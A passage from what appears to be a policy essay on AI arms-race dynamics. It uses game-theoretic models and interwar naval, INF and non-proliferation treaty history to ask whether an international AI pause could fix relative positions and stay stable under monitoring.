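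On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

On 2 December, three American agencies acknowledged that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant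 threat'* (2026).

This is good evidence that a lead in AI can be valuable to national security. The discoveries came from models that nobody outside the companies could use. The US government learned of the discoveries before the public did, so it had a chance to start protecting its own networks first. In principle, it could also have kept the weaknesses secret and used them to read other countries' messages.

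It is weaker evidence that such an asset lasts. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, which suggests that others could do the same. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". The announcement also reduced the advantage, because any country can now switch to the newer standards, which use different mathematics.

The timing would matter a great deal if a Chinese laboratory were on the same path. Anthropic and OpenAI had allowed several years to move their own systems, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. If China's best laboratories were six to seven months behind, as the open-weight models are on cyber capabilities, the two companies might have just enough time to finish, but many hospitals, banks and governments would take longer.

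The statement named no algorithm, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much an attack would cost, whether it would be practical, or whether the two companies found the same weakness. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. No one has shown that the US government used the weaknesses for spying, or that China had not already found them.

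If the United States alone had paused AI development, a rival might have found the weaknesses first and kept them secret. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But if every capable state had paused, AI would probably have taken longer to find the weaknesses, and everyone would have had more time to replace the old cryptography.

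### Why economic advantage is less positional

A hospital in Brazil is better off if it can use an American AI model to read scans, but living next to a country with better missiles brings no such benefit.

The RAND game can show how much this matters. In the earlier example, racing a cautious rival was worthwhile when 0.2 times the gap between winning and losing exceeded the danger, *c*. Suppose winning is worth 10 in either a military or a commercial race. Losing is worth 2 in the military race and 7 in the commercial race, where the loser can buy the winner's products.

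| Prize | Winner gets | Loser gets | Racing a cautious rival pays if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 10 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Commercial | 10 | 7 | 0.6 |

If the danger is 1, two countries that trust each other can both stay cautious in the commercial race but not in the military one. This is because more of the benefit reaches the loser in the commercial race, even though the prize is worth the same to the winner in both.

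Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that there is no such thing as a "GDP race", because no level of output ends economic competition. Unless the leader gains a decisive advantage, a country that falls behind can keep trading and catch up later.

Cheap open-weight models spread the benefits further. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agentic tasks that lifted Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion. If customers can get similar work for much less, the leaders' profit margins may shrink. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper alternative.

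This competition makes it harder for the leader to threaten to cut off other countries' access. A government that loses its subscription to the best American model can download a Chinese one that is about three months behind. That lag would be an inconvenience for most businesses, but it might matter more to an air force facing an opponent with the newer model.

Military and economic advantage overlap, since a commercial AI industry can also serve an army. Patell and Guest mention that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. A country that lost its AI industry to a pause would therefore bear some positional cost, even if no weapons were involved. But much of what a restrained state gives up commercially is an effort cost.

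If most of the stake is military, a treaty that limited the most dangerous systems and left ordinary products alone would prevent much of the loss of position relative to rivals that comes from restraint, while keeping much of the economic benefit. That works only as far as military and economic uses can be separated, and a general-purpose model that writes business software can also look for flaws in a rival's software.

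### How decisiveness changes the danger

The value of winning is one reason to cut corners. Another is the belief that a little more speed will decide who wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses the term *decisiveness* for how much extra speed affects who wins. This is different from a decisive strategic advantage, which concerns what the winner can do afterwards.

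Their model adds luck to the race described by Armstrong and colleagues. Performance is again capability minus the safety level, *s*, but the better performer no longer always wins. If one of two states is ahead by *k*, its chance of winning is

*e*<sup>*mk*</sup> / (1 + *e*<sup>*mk*</sup>),

where *m* is decisiveness. When *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. When *m* is very large, the state with the better performance almost always wins.

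The winner's safety level is still its chance of avoiding a disaster. Enmity is now written *η* (eta). Much like *W*, it is what a state loses if its rival wins safely.

If two equally capable states know they are equal, either can raise its chance of winning by *mε*/4 by cutting its safety level, *s*, by a tiny amount, *ε*. Winning instead of its rival is worth *ηs* to that state. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if that state wins, which it does half the time. The gain and loss balance when *s* = 2/(*mη*). If that figure is above 1, both states choose full safety.

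| Decisiveness, *m* | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Chance of disaster if *η* = 0.9 | Chance of disaster if *η* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 44% | 0% |
| 10 | 73% | 78% | 33% |
| 20 | 88% | 89% | 67% |

When the competitors are equal, only the product of *m* and *η* matters, so a huge prize does little harm if speed hardly affects who gets it, and a modest prize can be dangerous if a tiny lead decides the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that greater decisiveness usually raises the risk in their other cases too.

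The first atomic bomb fits this pattern. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, British and American officials were much more confident that a bomb was feasible. The United States spent heavily on the project and later went ahead with the first test, although some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

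The AI race may also be growing more predictable. Luck matters less when winning depends mainly on building larger data centres than when it depends on discovering an unknown method. If governments came to believe that computing power determined the winner, the model would predict less caution even if the prize stayed the same.

A clear lead makes the race safer when both sides know about it. In the extreme case where the side with the better performance always wins, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by *η*, up to a maximum of 1. With *η* at 0.9, a lead of 0.9 removes the risk, a lead of 0.45 leaves a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 leaves an 89% chance.

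Whether governments should reveal their capabilities therefore depends on what they would learn. Two states that discover they are close in capability will cut corners on safety, but they have less reason to if they discover they are far apart. In one set of examples, with *η* at 0.9, openness makes the race safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher.

Mistaken beliefs about who is ahead can make a race worse. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40.

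The danger also grows if the loser's project can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. Each state then bears part of the burden of safety while its rival gets much of the benefit. If both projects count equally, *η* is 0.9 and neither state knows how capable it is, each chooses only 55% of the safety it would choose if only the winner's project could cause a disaster. AI seems close to this case, because a laboratory in second place could also lose control of its system.

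The result about leads suggests that a pause could increase the risk of disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which presents a related model, finds that when rivalry is moderate, a lagging state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If a pause let the laggard catch up and then broke down, two nearly equal states could end up racing in earnest. In the extreme case above, shrinking the lead from 0.9 to 0.1 would raise the chance of disaster from zero to 89%.

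## Whether an agreement can hold relative positions fixed

In the ten-state example, no state loses position once all ten restrain themselves, however large the stake. If a real treaty worked the same way, the fear of falling behind would disappear as soon as the last capable rival signed, and each government would bear only the effort of restraint.

But the ten states start out equal, have no rivals outside the group and can see what the others are doing. Their ability to race also stays the same for as long as the treaty lasts. Real governments have tried to freeze their relative positions without most of these advantages, and their most ambitious attempt was to limit battleships.

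### Ranking the navies in 1922

After the First World War, the United States and Japan continued the naval building programmes they had begun during it, and Britain had to try to match them. At the Washington Conference in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that all three stop building capital ships (battleships and other very large warships) for ten years. They would also scrap those under construction and fix their total tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan.

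The three governments did not agree on their existing ranking. The Japanese delegation put the strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147, 100 and 70.5, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). On those figures, Hughes was asking Britain to give up a large lead and Japan to drop from about 70% of American strength to 60%. Britain accepted because it expected to come third if the race continued.

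For Japan, the ten percentage points could decide a war. Its navy calculated that it needed 70% of American strength to win in the western Pacific, close to its own ports, and the US Navy's estimate was similar. A ratio high enough for Japan to feel safe would make the Americans doubt that they could win, so no ratio could satisfy both.

They solved this by bargaining over bases as well as ships. Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister, accepted 60% in return for limits on Pacific fortifications, which became Article XIX of the treaty. Without strong bases in Guam and the Philippines, an American fleet would be weaker by the time it reached Japanese waters. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that this left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Hughes gave up little, because he expected Congress to refuse to pay for the bases.

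Katō also saw that the treaty would hold back American shipbuilding, as the National WWII Museum points out in *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Fanning (1995) writes in *Peace and Disarmament* that the United States could afford a naval race and Japan could not. Japan may therefore have been better off accepting official inferiority at 60% than entering a race that could have left it further behind.

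The powers scrapped ships as the Washington Naval Treaty required and cut their naval budgets. But the treaty limited total tonnage only for capital ships and aircraft carriers, so competition moved to cruisers and other smaller vessels. Britain then laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's history of the treaties.

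Competition in AI could shift in the same way. If a treaty capped the size of training runs, states could still compete by improving their algorithms or running more copies of their models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests also capping each state's total computing power, or capping what its models can do. A cap on what models can do would come closest to fixing relative positions, but it would need tests that a determined state could not cheat, which would be very hard to design.

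### What parity meant

In the summer of 1927, the three powers met at Geneva to extend the limits to smaller ships. The United States wanted parity with Britain in every class of warship, according to Szudarek's *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)*. Britain wanted to keep 70 cruisers, which it used to protect its empire's long sea routes. American admirals replied that even equal fleets would not give the two countries equal sea power. Britain had bases all over the world and a five-to-one lead in large merchant ships that it could convert into cruisers, as *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* explains.

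A limit on total tonnage could not settle the argument. For example, a limit of 300,000 tons would allow a navy 30 cruisers of 10,000 tons or 50 of 6,000 tons. The larger ships might be better in a battle, but 50 ships can patrol more sea routes than 30. The conference ended without an agreement.

When the powers met again in London in 1930, the Depression had made savings more urgent. *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference* reports that the powers had also concluded from Geneva that technical experts should only advise. An American senator and a Japanese ambassador worked out a compromise that gave Japan 69.75% of American strength in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers. The United States would not finish its last heavy cruiser until 1938, so Japan would still have 72.2% of American heavy cruiser strength in 1935, when the powers were due to negotiate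 again.

This compromise satisfied the diplomats but not Katō Kanji, the Japanese navy's chief of staff, who wanted a clear 70% in cruisers. The prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, believed Japan would lose an arms race, and needed the emperor's help to get the treaty approved. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he eventually died of his wounds. Katō's allies then drove the treaty's supporters out of influential positions in the navy.

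At the next conference, which opened in London in December 1935, Japan demanded a "common upper limit" for all three navies. Britain and the United States refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history, governments by then treated the size of a navy as a measure of status as well as safety. They also saw military spending as a way to revive their economies, so the savings from a treaty no longer appealed to them.

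The ratio contributed to the collapse, as did Japan's invasion of Manchuria and its departure from the League of Nations. Still, the naval treaties show that a state can be disadvantaged by its relative position even when all its rivals keep to the agreement. Japan did not fall further behind in battleships while the limits lasted, but it had to accept third place. Its leaders accepted this while they thought a race would be worse, and stopped when officers who disagreed gained control of naval policy.

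### China and the INF treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty avoided arguments about rank by setting the same limit, zero, for the United States and the Soviet Union. If both complied, neither could be ahead of the other in intermediate-range missiles. But the treaty did not bind China, and each one China built put both countries further behind.

The treaty therefore put the United States at a greater disadvantage even though its terms had not changed. That fits Zagare's view that China was the main reason for the American withdrawal, but the United States also accused Russia of cheating, so we cannot tell whether Chinese missiles alone would have ended the treaty. Some critics thought the American proposal for a three-way replacement was unrealistic, and others suspected that its real purpose was to undermine New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian nuclear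 weapons.

An AI pause could allow its members to resume development if an outsider came close to their level. That would limit how far they could fall behind, but it would also let a single outsider end the pause.

### When inspections help an enemy

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals would often do better to agree on the balance of power that a race would produce and save the money. They seldom do, and the usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they liked, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because inspectors would also learn things that could help an enemy.

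In their model, State A monitors State B, which may try to arm in secret. Suppose that each attempt costs B 1 and has a 5% chance of producing a weapon worth 100 to it, so an attempt is worth 5 − 1 = 4 on average. Suppose also that keeping the agreement is worth 10 to B, which it loses if A discovers the cheating. A always finds out if the attempt succeeds. If it fails, A's monitors detect it with probability *τ* (tau). Leaving aside any discount for later payoffs, A can deter B if

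10 × (0.05 + 0.95*τ*) ≥ 4,

which means that *τ* must be at least 37%.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, above which A would learn so much about B's bases and weaknesses that it would do better to attack or outbuild B than to keep the agreement. If that limit is 60%, the two states can agree on any level between 37% and 60%. If it is 30%, no level is both strict enough for A and safe enough for B. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

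The interwar powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft, partly because limits on battleships were easier to verify. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them without inspections. But a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Limits on land and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

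Iraq faced a similar problem, but the risk was to Saddam Hussein himself. Iraq had suspended its programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors at his palaces and at the office in charge of his security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

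The INF negotiators found a way to inspect that revealed less. American officials first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. They later proposed access to only one production site, with a sensor that could detect a banned missile leaving the factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

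The arms races that Coe and Vaynman discuss account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the problem is not rare. But their theory is better at explaining why states fail to agree than why agreements end. Japan, for example, left the agreement limiting battleships even though monitoring worked well enough.

A large data centre, like a battleship in a shipyard, is easy to see from outside. Its use is harder to check, because the same chips can run a business service, train a new model or do military work. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma of governments that want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. An inspector who tried to tell these uses apart might also see a company's most valuable algorithms.

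*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a device for AI chips similar to the INF sensor. A secure processor attached to each chip would confirm facts about how the chip was used, such as the size of a training run, without revealing the model. This would reduce the danger from inspections, but only if rival governments trusted the processor's design and manufacture.

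### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

A ranking frozen by agreement may become less secure over time, even if the states are honest and have good inspectors. Gan models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other in AI.

The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which supplies 81% of its progress at first. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn and must rely on its own slower research. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up, not six. In a simplified version where the follower's own research has a constant speed *a*, the catch-up time is

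ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*,

where *G* is the gap in capability and *δ* is the share of the gap that learning closes each month. When the follower initially gains about 3.9 times as much from learning as from its own research, this works out at twice the original lead.

Now suppose both countries agree to pause for 36 months. Neither builds a more capable system, but both keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. A secret project that starts later in the pause can use more chips, so it needs less time to reach the leader's frozen level. This shortens the leader's *response window*, the time it has to act before the breach becomes decisive.

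Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 unless the other catches it in time to respond, in which case both race and each gets 1. If the chance of being caught in time is *q*, cheating is worth *q* + 3.2(1 − *q*) on average. That falls to 2.5, the value of keeping the pause, when *q* is about 32%.

Inspectors therefore don't need to be certain of catching a cheater, but they have to work faster if the window is shorter. The pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring.

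| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out at month 18.9, when the follower needs only 6.9 months to catch up. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8. After that, the planned restart is so close that a secret project could not catch up before it. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause never begins. With a one-month delay in restarting the leader's programme, the gain runs out at month 14.8 instead of month 18.9.

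In this model, a pause is harder to keep when the two countries are more alike. A follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research catches up in 4.4 months. That is too short for the pause to begin unless monitoring becomes cheaper. Parity in computing power therefore makes an agreement less stable, although the naval powers argued for years over how to achieve parity.

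The exact months depend on assumptions. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan derives the 81% from them. Gan also assumes the growth in computing power, the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and notes that there is no evidence for choosing the values placed on survival and control. The model has no false alarms, and it fixes the follower's window for responding to a secret project by the leader at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the limit can move from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

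The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in Gan's simulation a leader that restarted on schedule would still reach the most advanced level first. A pause could last longer where a short lead matters less than the model assumes.

The general result, that a secret project can catch up sooner if computing power keeps growing, is more reliable than the dates. A treaty could slow this down by limiting the total number of AI chips as well as how states use them. Better algorithms would also let a secret project catch up sooner, and it would be harder to stop people from finding them.

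Gan also finds that when racing is extremely dangerous, a threat to restart the race is not believable early in a pause. In the underlying scenario, racing from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3% for a completed 36-month pause. At those odds, a leader that caught its rival cheating early on would rather keep waiting than restart the race. The threat becomes believable only after safety research has made racing less dangerous. With the original monitoring cost, cooperation then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

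### What a freeze is worth to each side

The value of a freeze to a government depends on what it expects to happen without one. Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead. If the lead would otherwise grow to 15, a freeze leaves the leader 5 points worse off in relative position and the follower 5 points better off. If the lead would otherwise shrink to 5, a freeze helps the leader instead. Agreement is hardest when both are optimistic, with the leader expecting a lead of 15 and the follower expecting 5. Each then expects to lose 5 points under a freeze, so the benefits in safety and saved effort would have to outweigh that loss for both.

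Negotiators know that arms limits can favour one side. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as three aims that states pursue in arms control talks, and argues that the Nixon administration combined several of them in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Maurer showing that the United States favoured limits on the kinds of weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. A government may therefore suspect that its rival's proposal for restraint is an attempt to catch up or stay ahead.

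*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* distinguishes two promises a leading state could make. A *balance of power guarantee* would stop it from getting much further ahead, perhaps by capping its computing power or requiring it to share its best models. A *sovereignty guarantee* would let it keep advancing as long as it did not threaten other states' security, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

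Leaders would generally prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee because they could keep most of the benefits of being ahead. Followers have good reason to want more. A leader can promise not to build a known kind of missile defence, but nobody can list every future technology that might defeat a nuclear deterrent. By the time such a technology appeared, the follower might be too weak to bargain, so it would do better to demand a balance of power guarantee early.

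In Gan's model, a freeze that preserves a large lead gives the follower less reason to cooperate. Suppose the leader would have 60% of the control over what happens after a race, and a pause preserves this share. The leader then gains 1.62 from pausing instead of racing, while the follower gains only 1.38. The follower also has more to gain by breaking out of the pause and taking all the control. Cooperation holds until month 2.9, compared with month 18.9 when control is shared equally.

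### Technology in return for restraint

A leader could try to make up for this by paying the follower to stay behind. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) explain why payment may not work. If the leader pays everything at once, the follower can take the money and then race. If the leader pays in instalments, it can stop once it is so far ahead that the follower no longer poses a threat. The follower can foresee this and refuse the deal.

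Stafford and Trager propose that the leader share some of its discoveries while the follower agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its word. It also saves the follower from repeating the leader's research and mistakes. They find that such a deal can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

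When being first is very valuable, the deal works only if the gap between the leader and the follower is neither too small nor too large. A leader that is far ahead has little reason to share anything, while a follower that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to drop out.

The model for this bargain is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to pursue them and received help with civilian nuclear power. Stafford and Trager report that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have done so. They think civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons, although protection by nuclear-armed allies also discouraged proliferation. Critics worry that the assistance spread knowledge useful for making bombs.

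That worry is greater for AI, where the same discovery can improve both a medical service and a weapon. Sharing research would also shorten the response window by helping the follower learn from the leader and catch up faster. Gan calculates that if the follower learned from the leader at half the usual rate, it would need 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12.

The leader could avoid this by letting the follower use its models without sharing the knowledge needed to build them. Secure chips could let the follower run a model privately but not copy it, and could prevent the leader from withdrawing access. But a follower that only used the leader's models might lose the ability to race, and in Stafford and Trager's bargain the leader keeps its promises because the follower can still race.

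Safety research is better to share, as long as it does little to make models more capable. In Gan's example, if the follower matches the leader's safety research during the pause, the pause lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. The lower risk makes cooperation more valuable to both sides, so each has less reason to cheat, while the follower's catch-up time stays the same.

### Concessions to a reluctant leader

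Other concessions could also make a pause last longer, depending on who receives them. Suppose the leader gives the follower something worth 0.1, such as access to a market, for as long as both comply. By Gan's formulas, the pause is then worth 2.4 to the leader and 2.6 to the follower, and it holds until about month 22. If the follower gives the leader 0.1 instead, the pause ends before month 12. But if the leader gave away 0.3, it would be so tempted to cheat that the pause could not begin.

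This is a problem if the leader is the one that needs persuading to sign. The United States was in that position in 1921, because it could afford a naval race better than its rivals. Britain gave up its claim to the largest navy, Japan accepted 60% of the capital ship tonnage allowed to each of the other two, and Britain and Japan ended an alliance that had worried the Americans.

An American government reluctant to pause AI might likewise want China to accept a smaller share of computing power. In Gan's model, this would lengthen the response window by slowing a secret Chinese project, but would also make the agreement less attractive to China. A promise to stop stealing or copying American models might be a smaller sacrifice for China and would still slow its progress. The current dialogue between the United States and China has set no limits on AI capabilities that either side could tie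 such a concession to.

China would probably ask the United States to relax its chip controls. Relaxing them could persuade China to join a pause, but the extra chips would also help it catch up sooner if it later broke the agreement.
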